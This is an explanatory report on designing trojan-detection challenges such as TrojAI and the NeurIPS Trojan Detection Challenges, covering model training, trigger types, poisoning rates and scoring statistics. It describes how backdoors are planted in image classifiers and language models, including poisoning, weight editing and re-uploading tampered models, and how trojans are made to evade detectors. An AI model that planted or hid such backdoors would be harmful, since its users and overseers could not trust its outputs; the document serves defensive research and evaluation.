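# Designing trojan detection challenges: model populations, trigger types and scoring

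## Trojaned models and the challenges built to detect them

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that stays hidden until a particular feature appears in the network's input. A neural network is software whose answers depend on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the network answers correctly on a set of examples. Its behaviour isn't written down as rules, so nobody can find a trojan by reading the code. In a trojan detection challenge, organizers train a population of networks, plant trojans in some of them, give the networks to entrants and score how well they tell the trojaned networks from the clean ones. Some challenges also ask what the trojan does or how to remove it.

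### How a trojan gets into a model

TrojAI, the largest of these challenges, began with traffic signs. It was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. For the early rounds, its test team pasted a picture of a traffic sign onto a street scene and added a small red polygon, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026).

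Suppose an attacker wants a sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a red polygon sits on it. In data poisoning, the attacker pastes the polygon onto some of the stop signs in the training set and changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Ordinary training fits the network to all the examples, including the altered ones, so it learns both the correct labels and the attacker's exception. The network still classifies stop signs without the polygon correctly, so it passes any acceptance test that uses only ordinary images.

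The polygon is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. The poisoning rate, or trigger fraction, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the altered label. If 100 images in a set of 10,000 are altered this way, the rate is 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network shows the planted behaviour. If a tester pastes the polygon onto 1,000 stop sign images that were not used in training and the network labels 980 of them "speed limit", the ASR is 98%.

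Organizers tend to want a high attack success rate (ASR). In one track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants built trojans themselves, and each trojan needed an ASR above 97% to qualify (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). The poisoning rate can still be very low. Reese and colleagues cite an attack on recommender systems that worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, and others that worked at 0.005%, or five examples in 100,000.

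An attacker with access to the weights may edit them directly instead of poisoning the training data, and a few attacks hide the trojan in the network's architecture. Data poisoning is still the most common method in the research literature, and the challenges have mostly used it. Other kinds of model can also be trained to respond to a trigger with a planted behaviour. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase and the planted behaviour a particular piece of text. In a forecasting model, the trigger may be a short wave in the input data, which the model then repeats in its forecast.

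Trojans can be hard to distinguish from other flaws in a network. A network that keeps confusing two kinds of sign may carry a trojan, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned after training to make an untampered network err, add to the difficulty, because a patch that flips the labels of a clean network looks much like a trigger from the outside. Networks also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which the TrojAI teams call natural trojans. A real trojan differs from all of these because someone trained it in on purpose, but the person inspecting the network cannot see how it was trained. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a problem throughout the program. Its test team tried to limit them by building networks that were accurate and, as far as was reasonable, robust to adversarial examples.

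### What the buyer holds

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who attacks, who defends and what each has to work with. In the threat model behind these challenges, an organization buys or downloads a trained network from a third party. It has the weights but has never seen the training data. It can run the network on its own inputs and may have some ordinary examples of the task. Before using the network, it must judge whether there is a trojan, without knowing the trigger or the target label.

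The program page for IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a classifier that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and a trojan that makes it label anyone with a military patch a civilian. The attacker can put the patch on at will. For the trojan to stay unnoticed, the trigger should also be rare in normal operation, or at least present only when the attacker wants it.

IARPA argues that developers cannot rely on checking the training data, because they increasingly use vast, public, crowdsourced datasets that are impractical to secure, and many start from a network that somebody else has published. Trojans can survive this reuse. BadNets, the 2017 attack that Reese and colleagues credit as the first backdoor in an image classifier, persisted when the network was trained on a new task. An attacker can download a popular model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face,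 fine-tune it (continue training it on new data) to insert a trojan, and upload the result under a similar name.

The buyer can try to detect a trojan or to mitigate it. Detection lets the buyer refuse a suspicious network, but it can miss a trojan. Mitigation alters the network to try to disable any trojan. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, which is a needless loss if the network was clean, and it does not guarantee that the trojan is gone.

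No challenge reproduces the buyer's position exactly, and the differences mostly help entrants. TrojAI and the 2022 challenge released labelled networks, clean and trojaned, from the same population as the test networks. A real buyer would rarely have such a collection, and TrojAI reduced its own over time, in some later rounds to one clean and one trojaned network. The 2023 challenge, which moved to language models, gave entrants even more help. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants received every target string and only had to find the triggers.

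The European Space Agency's 2025 Trojan Horse Hunt concerned models that forecast spacecraft telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026), entrants received the clean model from which the organizers had made all the poisoned ones, and were told the trigger's length and that a poisoned model repeats its trigger. Providing the clean model is reasonable because the scenario is a security check on an updated version of a model already in use. Providing the trigger's length is harder to justify as realistic, as the organizers acknowledge; they fixed it to keep the problem manageable.

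### Two ways of looking for a trojan

Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it. The detector reduces each layer's weights to a set of features, such as the mean, the largest value, or the singular values of the weight matrix (numbers that describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions). A classifier then learns from labelled clean and trojaned networks which features indicate a trojan. For example, if a trigger sends every class to one target label, the last layer has to accept a much wider range of signals for that label than for the others, so positive weights accumulate in its row of the matrix. The trained classifier can judge a new network quickly. However, training requires a supply of labelled networks, the signal fades in large architectures, and the buyer receives a suspicion score without a trigger to support it.

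Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger from the network's behaviour. The detector takes some ordinary images, picks a candidate target label, and searches for a small change that makes the network assign that label to all of them. The search follows gradients, which measure how the network's output shifts as each pixel changes. The detector repeats this for other labels and compares the sizes of the changes. Making a clean network read every sign as "speed limit" should take a large alteration, so if a few pixels are enough, and only for that label, a planted trigger is a likely reason. Searching across labels takes a lot of computing. K-Arm, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, cut scanning time by 62 to 99% against two well-known predecessors by concentrating on the labels whose candidate triggers were small or shrinking fast. Many inversion methods also assume that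 the trigger is a compact patch, so a colour filter over the whole image can defeat them, and natural shortcuts in clean networks can cause false alarms.

Both kinds of detector output a number for each network, and the challenges have graded those numbers mainly with two metrics. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some organizers write AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Cross-entropy is the average penalty on the detector's stated probabilities. If the detector gives a network probability *p* of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln *p* if the network has one and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, so the penalty grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty.

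### TrojAI and its successors

IARPA announced TrojAI at a meeting for prospective bidders on 26 February 2019, published the solicitation on 2 May and started the program in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public leaderboard on which outside teams could compete with the teams under contract. Each round had its own models, triggers and leaderboard. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, malware, network traffic, and reinforcement learning agents in small simulated environments. In 2022 IARPA extended the program into a second phase, which added more domains and the task of mitigating trojans. The program added large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and held the first round on them in April 2024. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

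The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, grew out of doubt about results like TrojAI's. Mazeika and colleagues note that detectors often scored above 90% AUROC on existing attacks, but that there was some evidence attackers could make trojans much harder to find. They therefore trained their trojaned networks to resemble clean ones, and ran a track in which entrants tried to build trojans that evaded a set of standard detectors. According to its organizers' abstract, the following year's NeurIPS edition, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), paired the search for triggers with a red teaming track, where entrants tried to draw specific undesirable behaviours out of a model fine-tuned to avoid them. The red teaming track falls outside the definition used here because it involved no planted trigger.

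The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition was a separate contest for removing trojans. IEEE Computer Society (2023) announced its results, which came out at a workshop in May 2023. The table's dates for the two NeurIPS challenges come from the listing for *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* on CodaLab, which hosted both.

| Challenge | Dates | Models | Task | Size | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
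| TrojAI | 2020–2024 | Image classifiers, object detectors, text models, malware detectors, game-playing agents, large language models | Say whether a model is trojaned; from 2024, also remove the trojan | 19,264 models in 27 rounds; up to 31 teams in a round | Reese and colleagues; Kotowski and colleagues |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2022 | 19 July to 5 November 2022 | Image classifiers | Detect trojans; name the target label; locate the trigger; build evasive trojans | About 8,000 networks; 193 teams joined, 70 submitted | Mazeika and colleagues |
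| IEEE Trojan Removal Competition | Results on 5 May 2023 | Image classifiers | Remove the trojan | 44 teams; 1,706 submissions | IEEE Computer Society |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2023 | 26 July to 6 November 2023 | Language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters | Find the triggers for given target strings | 1,000 trojans in each model; up to 26 teams | Maloyan and colleagues; Kotowski and colleagues |
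| Trojan Horse Hunt | 29 May to 29 August 2025 | Forecasting models for spacecraft telemetry | Reconstruct the trigger | 45 poisoned models and 1 clean; 217 teams | Kotowski and colleagues |

The team counts are only roughly comparable. Kotowski and colleagues report up to 18 teams for the 2022 challenge because they count only teams in the detection task, while the organizers count every team that submitted to any track.

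The task column matters more for interpreting the results. Only TrojAI and the 2022 challenge tested whether entrants could tell if a model contained a trojan, which is the first thing a buyer would want to know. In the 2023 challenge and the Trojan Horse Hunt, entrants knew that every model under test contained at least one. A method that recovers triggers well under those conditions may still raise false alarms on clean models, which those two contests did not measure.

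An organizer starting from nothing has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. How to train the models: how many, in which architectures, from scratch or by fine-tuning a published network, and how to keep the clean and trojaned ones alike in everything except the trojan.
2. Which triggers to plant, what they should make the model do, and how much of the training data to poison.
3. How to divide the models into training, test and holdout sets, and whether to test on kinds of attack that the training models do not contain.
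4. Where the entries run, on the entrants' own machines or on a sealed server, with how much computing time and under what rules.
5. How to score a yes-or-no answer, and whether a well-judged probability should count for more than a correct ranking.
6. How to score an entry that recovers the trigger or removes the trojan, when several different triggers may work and removal may damage the model.
7. What to claim for the final ranking, given that each of the earlier choices favours some methods over others.

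## Training the clean and trojaned models

Organizers want the trojan to be the only systematic difference between their clean and trojaned models, so that a detector has to respond to the trojan itself. This is difficult because planting a trojan changes how a network trains, and discarding failed attempts changes the population again. If the trojaned models are slightly less accurate than the clean ones, or need more passes through the training data, a detector can score well by detecting that difference alone.

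### From a task to an accepted model

Organizers start by choosing a task and one or more architectures, meaning the layout of a network's layers. For the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues used four image collections common in trojan research. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Wide Residual Networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), and Vision Transformers on GTSRB (German traffic signs). This gave entrants varied networks but tied each architecture to particular data. If a detector does badly on the traffic-sign networks, nobody can tell whether the transformers or the signs are the cause. *Odyssey* (2020) describes Odysseus, a research collection of 3,460 models that avoids this problem for two of its three image sets by using the same four architectures on both.

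The mix of architectures affects the scores. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, one team's detectors classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models correctly but only 67% of the MobileNet v2 models. Scores also depend on a network's capacity relative to the difficulty of its task. Reese and colleagues explain that a network working near its full capacity has little room for a trojan, so the traces stand out in its weights. A large network with an easy task has many spare parameters, and the traces blend into them. An organizer can therefore make a round harder for weight analysis by giving large networks easy tasks, without changing the triggers.

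Most organizers trojan half of their models. About 50% of TrojAI's 19,264 released models carried a trojan, as did half of the networks in the 2022 detection track and roughly half of those in Odysseus. An even split gives close to the most precise score for a given number of models. It does not estimate how common trojans are in practice, and they are presumably much rarer among popular models that people download. In the 2022 tracks on target labels and trigger locations, every network had a trojan because the task was to determine what the trojan did.

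The organizers then train the networks, poisoning the data for some of them, and test each one. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the open-source tool that the program built for this. For a classifier, the tool measures performance on three sets of test data: all clean examples, examples with the trigger, and clean examples of the classes that the trigger targets. The third measurement catches damage that the overall average hides. In a network with 25 equally common classes, an accuracy drop of 50 points on stop signs lowers overall accuracy by only two points. The tool cannot run these checks automatically for game-playing agents because every environment measures success differently, so organizers have to set their own pass mark.

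The thresholds for accepting a trained model vary a good deal. *Odyssey* counts a trojaned model as invalid if its validation accuracy is not close to a clean model's, and gives a gap of 2% as an example. TrojAI's August 2023 question-answering round required an F1 score above 0.75 on clean questions and on triggered questions separately. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the model's answer matches the expected one. The April 2024 language-model round required each trigger in a model to reach an ASR above 95%, and the model to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 0.25.

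Many trained models fail or turn out to be surplus. For the April 2024 round, the organizers trained 209 models and released 24. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, poisoning rate, position of the target text and fine-tuning method. These settings allow 320 combinations, not counting the choice of trigger or target phrase, and the organizers could not know in advance which would produce a reliable trojan.

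Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models across the program. More than half of them, 15,464, came from the March 2021 round on sentiment classification (judging whether a review is positive), which released 2,664 models. The true total is higher, because the count covers ten rounds and omits the April 2024 one. The count does not give a failure rate, because some leftovers were extras and others were models that missed the criteria for accuracy or ASR, according to NIST's download page for them, part of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The institute warns there that the leftovers "should not be considered high quality". The checks also missed some errors in the models, which led another part of the test team to leave some rounds out of a later analysis of detector performance.

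Rejecting weak trojans means that a challenge measures how well detectors find trojans that work nearly every time, but an attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, may accept a less reliable trojan. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used rejected models to test whether this matters. For the question-answering round, they took models that had passed on clean questions but failed on triggered ones, where most scored between 0.1 and 0.4. They then reran every submission teams had made up to March 2024. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so detectors that worked on strong trojans mostly worked on weak ones too.

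The result for large language models was less comforting. The researchers assembled 12 models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%, and reran the best submission from each team. Four of those submissions had scored an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but on the weaker trojans their scores varied widely, and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the size of the drop, but organizers who keep only trojans with a high ASR should expect their scores to overstate how well some detectors work.

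Rejecting models can also create the kind of difference between clean and trojaned models that organizers are trying to avoid. If trojans work only in models trained at high learning rates, the accepted trojaned models will all have high learning rates. If the clean models have a mixture, a detector can then learn to recognize the learning rate. Organizers can prevent this by matching the clean models to the accepted trojaned ones on each training setting, which is one good reason to train more models than a round needs.

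### From scratch or from a shared base

Training from scratch starts each network with random weights. There are many optimization basins, regions of low training error in which networks do the task about equally well, and networks with different random starts usually end up in different ones. Two such networks can behave almost identically while having very different weights. Even if they solve the task in the same way, their hidden units may be in a different order, so that weights at the same position in the two networks do not correspond.

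Fine-tuning starts every network from one published base and moves the weights only a little, so the copies stay in the same loss basin with their units in the same order. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base, 0.501 in a clean copy and 0.530 in a trojaned copy. A detector can subtract the base and find that this weight moved 30 times as far in the trojaned copy. In networks trained from scratch, the same position might hold 0.9 in one clean network and −0.4 in the next, and a shift of 0.03 is negligible next to that variation.

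Reese and colleagues report that training from scratch made weight analysis particularly hard, and that fine-tuning from a single base made trojan detection "significantly easier". Teams found partial remedies for networks trained from scratch, such as sorting each layer's weights by size, which removes the problem of the units' order. Trigger inversion, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch, so how organizers train a population also influences which kind of method wins.

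TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever it could, because this produced more varied models and a harder detection problem. The object detection rounds were among the first to start from public pretrained networks, and every round on large language models used fine-tuning. The training method therefore changed at about the same time as the domain and the size of the networks, so comparing detection scores between early and late rounds is risky.

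Whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is more realistic depends on the attack. An attacker who tampers with a popular downloadable model fine-tunes it, and a buyer who knows which model it came from can often get the original for comparison. A contractor who builds a classifier for one customer may well train it from scratch, which leaves no original to compare it with.

Organizers who make trojaned models by fine-tuning a base model need to fine-tune the clean models too, with the same settings and the same data minus the poison. If the clean models are untouched copies of the base, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging every model that differs from it.

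To make their trojaned networks resemble clean ones, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned them from clean networks and penalized drift away from the clean population. They also trained the networks to respond to the exact trigger but not to similar patterns. Three well-known detectors that the organizers ran as baselines reached AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.74 on the detection track, although the best entrants still ranked the networks almost perfectly. Trojans added by fine-tuning clean networks can thus be easy or hard to detect, depending on whether the organizers try to hide them.

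### Clean models that look trojaned

TrojAI's organizers aimed for accurate networks, but ordinary misclassification still caused many false positives. If a clean network already confuses two road signs, a small change to the image is enough to make it classify one as the other. Teams had to write filters to remove these false positives.

The accuracy of trojaned models also affected how hard they were to detect, but not always in the same direction. In the February 2021 image round, detectors had more trouble with less accurate trojaned models, but in September 2022 they had more trouble with more accurate ones. In the meantime, the teams had changed their detectors and the organizers had changed and rebalanced the models, so it's hard to say which change reversed the pattern.

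TrojAI added artificial fog and rain to training images, but in the February 2021 round it did not control how often they appeared in each model's training data. These frequencies were so unevenly distributed across models that the test team could not draw meaningful conclusions about the effects of weather. By September 2022 the organizers controlled the frequency of both, and the effect proved small, with detectors right on 86.7% of models with little fog and 83.9% of models with more. Challenge designers should balance each factor across the population before training, even if it seems unrelated to trojans.

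TrojAI used adversarial training in its third image round and later to make its networks harder to fool with adversarial examples. The method generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Its strength depends on epsilon, the largest change the method may make to an input.

Adversarial training may also have led detectors to mistake some clean models for trojaned ones. For each round, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, part of TrojAI's test team, took each team's best submission and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged as trojaned. Over the first 12 rounds, the laboratory's figures add up to 126 of 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share was 14% in both the first round and the March 2021 sentiment round, and 1% in September 2022.

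The laboratory then looked for training settings that the listed models had in common. For each setting, it drew 10,000 random subsets of models and flagged the setting if the listed models stood out more than 95% of the subsets did. In the February 2021 image round, it flagged only epsilon, because the listed models tended to have had the strongest adversarial training. About one setting in 20 would be flagged by chance, but the same pattern appeared in the March 2021 round. Adversarial training may therefore have made some clean models look suspicious, although many other clean models with a high epsilon caused no trouble and the laboratory did not establish a cause.

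In the March 2021 round, half of the listed models were trained on the same one of 11 text datasets, Amazon's grocery and gourmet food data. Training on that dataset may produce networks with odd shortcuts, or the detectors may have handled it badly. In either case, an organizer would want to use the same mix of datasets for clean and trojaned models, so that detectors cannot mistake the effects of one dataset for signs of a trojan.

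The test team came to call natural trojans "natural vulnerabilities", since nobody planted them. The team defines one as a feature of the input that changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer. In its example, a network that sorts aerial photographs learns to associate soccer fields with schools, so it labels a military base as a school if the base has a soccer field. An enemy who knew this could build a soccer field to cause the error.

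The team tested whether clean models contain vulnerabilities strong enough to pass for triggers. Using the models from the September 2022 image round, it tuned patches to make each network misread signs in a consistent way. It tried three sizes of patch, on the sign and in the background. Large patches often fooled clean and trojaned networks alike, since a patch over 50 to 75% of a sign largely replaces it. Patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign are a fairer comparison because they are about the size of the program's polygon triggers. On trojaned networks, this search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches that shared neither a source nor a target label with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign had an attack success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

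The test team concluded from this that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the program's scores. That may be true of the September 2022 round, which the result comes from, but that round had the fewest suspicious clean models, one in 108. The published attacks do not cover the March 2021 text round, which had 36 in 252.

The team also proposed a way to score vulnerabilities directly. For one class of images, it compares the network's error rate *p* on *n* images that have some feature with its error rate *p′* on *n′* images that lack it:

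z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here *p\** is the error rate on all the images. A score far from zero means the feature affects the errors by more than chance would explain. The team tried this on a network it had fine-tuned to sort satellite images into about 60 categories. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a score of −14.3 against images from the rest of the day. The team chose this time window from many because its score was the most extreme, which inflates the figure. The team has not yet checked whether networks with high scores are the ones that detectors wrongly flag, so the score cannot yet help organizers decide which clean models to leave out.

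There is even less evidence about natural trojans in large language models. Reese and colleagues list a study under natural trojans, but its experiments concern planted ones. The researchers examined a poisoned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and compared a clean Gemma 2 (9 billion) with two poisoned copies. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word as it writes the next. The poisoned Gemma models gave their own trigger words more attention than the clean model did, in a test with five prompts per trigger. The study does not estimate how often a clean language model has a shortcut that a detector would mistake for a trojan, and organizers of language-model rounds have no established way to screen for such shortcuts.

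### How many models a round needs

The size of the test set determines how far anyone can trust the scores. The relevant quantity is the standard error of the AUC, the typical distance between a detector's score on one test set and the score that it would get on an unlimited supply of similar models. A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates it for a true AUC of *A*, with *m* trojaned and *n* clean test models:

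SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random trojaned models both get a higher score than one random clean model. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random trojaned model gets a higher score than two random clean ones. For a detector with a true AUC (A) of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, A(1 − A) + 49(Q₁ − A²) + 49(Q₂ − A²) = 0.090 + 0.401 + 2.089 = 2.580. Dividing by 50 × 50 = 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032 for the AUC.

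The table shows the formula's results for real test sets, assuming half the models in each are trojaned. The counts come from Reese and colleagues for TrojAI and from Mazeika and colleagues for the 2022 challenge.

| Population | All models | Test models | Standard error at a true AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, language models, April 2024 | 24 | 12 | 0.098 |
| TrojAI, game-playing agents, September 2024 | 144 | 48 | 0.047 |
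| TrojAI, first image round, June 2020 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.032 |
| TrojAI, images, February 2021 | 1,583 | 288 | 0.019 |
| TrojAI, sentiment, March 2021 | 2,664 | 504 | 0.014 |
| NeurIPS 2022, detection track | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 |

A score will usually fall within two standard errors of the true value. On the 100 test models of TrojAI's first round, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 could easily score from 0.84 to 0.96. On the 1,000 test models of 2022, the range narrows to 0.88 to 0.92. Ranking two detectors on the same models is somewhat easier than these ranges suggest, because both are tested on the same hard cases and much of the random error cancels out. Still, a gap of 0.02 between two teams on 100 models is very weak evidence that one detector is better.

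With 12 test models, even a perfect score is weak evidence of how good a detector is. A detector that guesses would separate six clean and six trojaned models perfectly only once in 924 tries, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for a score of 1.0. But a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would separate them perfectly about one time in five, if its scores follow a normal distribution in each group. When several teams score 1.0 on such a test set, as four did in April 2024, the results cannot show which of them is best.

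The even split reduces the standard error, which would rise from 0.032 to 0.066 with 10 trojaned and 90 clean models instead of 50 of each. An organizer who wants a more realistic share of trojans needs many more models to get the same precision.

All of this assumes that the test models are independent draws from the population of interest. Models that share a base aren't independent, because they inherit the same quirks, and a detector that happens to suit one base will do well on all its copies. A thousand fine-tuned copies of one network would give a very precise AUC for that network, but almost no information about how the detector would do on another. The standard errors in the table are therefore too small for the fine-tuned rounds if they are meant to show how precisely we know a detector's performance on language models generally. To measure that, organizers need more bases, since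 extra copies of the same base don't help.

Precision trades off against training time. Reese and colleagues estimate that one of the simpler models, such as an image classifier, takes 5 to 10 hours to train on an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor. At that rate, the 1,392 models of the August 2020 image round would need roughly 7,000 to 14,000 processor hours, or 36 to 72 days on a server with eight A100s. Leftover models add to the total. The February 2021 round had 1,583 released models and 1,835 leftovers, which together would need roughly 17,000 to 34,000 processor hours at the same rate.

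The standard error falls with the square root of the number of test models, so halving it takes about four times as many. Going from 100 test models to 400 would cut the error from 0.032 to 0.016 but take another 1,500 to 3,000 hours of computing time. In the August 2020 round, however, 1,104 of the 1,392 models went to entrants as training examples, which don't make the ranking more precise, and only 144 went to the test set. TrojAI later released fewer training models to make the task more realistic, which also freed computing time that organizers could put into larger test sets.

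A challenge cannot include a model for every combination of settings. For the February 2021 round, the test team estimated that the settings it cared about allowed about 900 million models, and it could analyse only about 300. A round that varies everything at once therefore gives hardly any information about each setting. Designers can learn more from the same computing time by varying a few factors and giving every value of each factor the same number of clean and trojaned models.

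For language models, size is the main constraint. The 24 models from April 2024 take up 305 gigabytes, about 13 gigabytes each, while a model from the first image round takes up about a tenth of a gigabyte. The smallest TrojAI round, on removing trojans from language models, had just 23 models. Planting trojans by editing weights directly would take fewer resources. BadEdit, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and in its developers' tests it often reached an ASR near 100% in models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. But it changes only selected parts of the network, so a detector with access to the base model could probably find trojans planted this way by looking for the few places where the weights differ.

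## Choosing triggers, their effects and poisoning rates

To plant a trojan, organizers choose a trigger and the effect it has on the model's output. Most detectors rely on assumptions about one or the other, such as that the trigger is small or that it sends every input to the same label. These detectors score misleadingly well in a round whose triggers all fit their assumptions, so organizers mix several kinds of trigger and, over time, use ones that fit the assumptions less well.

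### Patches and colour filters

In TrojAI's August 2020 image round, a trigger was either a polygon or a colour filter. The polygon went onto the sign itself, like a sticky note on a stop sign. According to NIST's documentation for the round, *image classification aug2020*, software generated polygons that varied in shape and number of sides and covered 2% to 25% of the image. The filter altered the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. The organizers used five filters modelled on Instagram's, such as Nashville and Kelvin.

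Filter triggers can defeat trigger inversion methods that look for an unusually small change. A sepia tone, for example, alters every pixel, so the trojan's target label does not stand out. TrojAI later added texture to its polygon triggers, which made those harder to reconstruct too.

Researchers have published many other kinds of trigger. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector against eight attacks. Besides patches and colour changes, the triggers include a sinusoidal wave laid over the image, a slight warping of its geometry, and patterns that differ from one image to the next. For each combination of image set and label mapping, the test used 20 trojaned models per attack and 160 clean models. This range of attacks tests a detector more broadly than polygons and filters alone. However, a trigger that differs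 between images would be awkward in a challenge that asks entrants to reconstruct it, because there would be no single pattern to submit.

### Conditions on when a trigger fires

A global trigger sends every input to the target label, which researchers also call an all-to-one mapping. A conditional trigger works only on some inputs. TrojAI (2020) announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* that the December 2020 round was the first to allow conditional triggers and the first to allow several triggers in one model.

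The program used conditions on the object's class and on the trigger's position and colour. The table shows how each would work for a trojan that makes a network label stop signs "speed limit". The last column gives a training example that would teach the network the condition.

| Trigger | When the trojan fires | Training example that teaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The polygon is on any sign | None needed |
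| Class-conditional | The polygon is on a stop sign | A yield sign with the polygon, labelled "yield" |
| Spatial-conditional | The polygon is at the bottom left of the stop sign | A stop sign with the polygon at the top right, labelled "stop" |
| Spectral-conditional | The polygon on the stop sign is red | A stop sign with a blue polygon, labelled "stop" |

The examples in the last column carry a trigger but keep their correct label. TrojAI's test team deliberately added images like these, with the trigger on classes the trojan was not meant to affect. Without them, the only polygons in the training data would be on stop signs labelled "speed limit", and the network could get every training example right by learning that a polygon means "speed limit", whatever sign it is on. The trojan would then fire on yield signs too, and the organizers would have accidentally planted a global trigger.

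Adding yield signs that have the polygon but are still labeled "yield" causes errors for a network that responds to the polygon alone. Training then pushes the network towards a rule that depends on both the polygon and the sign. Organizers can also use these images to check that the network has learned the intended rule. If some models were in the wrong group, a later comparison between global and class-conditional triggers would mean little.

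It makes sense to also include harmless polygons in the clean models' training data. Otherwise only the trojaned networks will have been trained on polygons, and a detector could learn to recognize that difference, which would not help it detect trojans in general.

Trigger inversion takes more computation when the trigger is class-conditional. With a global trigger, the detector can mix images from all classes and search once for each possible target label, so a network with 25 classes needs 25 searches. A class-conditional trigger works on only a few images in such a mix, so its effect is hard to detect. The detector may have to search once for every pair of source and target class, or 25 × 24 = 600 times. Mirzaei and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse and ABS, two of the best-known detectors, mainly handle all-to-one attacks.

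### Triggers that must match exactly

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used only global triggers, but made the networks respond to a much narrower range of trigger patterns. Half of the trojaned networks in the detection track had patch triggers, and the other half had triggers that covered the whole image. For a patch, Mazeika and colleagues set each pixel at random to black or white, and gave every network a patch with its own size and position. For the whole-image attack, they drew a random value for every pixel and colour channel and blended the resulting noise *t* into the image *x* to give (1 − α)*x* + α*t*, where the fraction α controls the trigger's strength.

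They also picked each trojan's target label at random. If many networks shared a pattern or a target label, entrants could learn it from the training models and look for it in the test models. With random choices, a detector has to look for traces that trojans of this type leave regardless of pattern or label.

Random patterns have a weakness, because a trojaned network often responds to noise that merely resembles its trigger. A tester can then set off the trojan without knowing the trigger. *Tracks*, the challenge's page of rules, describes a baseline detector that does this. It puts random triggers on ordinary images, runs them through the network, averages the output probabilities and calculates the entropy of the average:

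H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the average probability of class *k*. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread and falls as they concentrate on one class.

If random patches do not confuse a clean classifier for the ten handwritten digits, its average output over an even mix of digits is about 0.1 for each class, so the entropy of that average is ln 10 = 2.30. If random patches set off the trojan in another network half the time, its target label gets an average probability of 0.55 and the other nine get 0.05 each, which lowers the entropy to 1.68. The detector would correctly give the trojaned network a higher suspicion score.

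To defeat this detector, the organizers trained their trojaned networks for high specificity, meaning that they respond to the exact trigger but ignore similar patterns. Like putting triggers on the wrong classes, this narrows the conditions under which the trojan fires. High specificity suits an attacker who can edit the digital input directly, but it is less realistic for some other attacks. A sticker on a real stop sign looks different as a car approaches, so an attacker using one would need a trojan that tolerates some variation.

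### Several triggers and other effects

TrojAI planted up to four triggers in a model, each with its own source and target class. One polygon could make the model label class 2 as class 3, while another made it label class 5 as class 1. A single source class could also have two targets, with a red polygon changing the label from class 2 to class 3 and a blue one changing it to class 4. The triggers in a model must look different enough for the network to tell them apart, and no trigger can have two conflicting effects on the same class.

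The program could have used more than four triggers, but the test team was concerned that extra ones would increase ordinary misclassification. Even two triggers can be a problem for some detectors. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, UMD, which detects trojans that link several source and target classes, assumes that a model has one dominant trigger pattern. MM-BD, another detector, struggles when there is more than one target label.

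Object detection allowed more varied effects. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. TrojAI's triggers could delete a box, add a false one, move an existing one or change its label. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra but still find all the others in the picture. A deleted box may be more useful to an attacker than a wrong label, because the output then contains no sign of the object.

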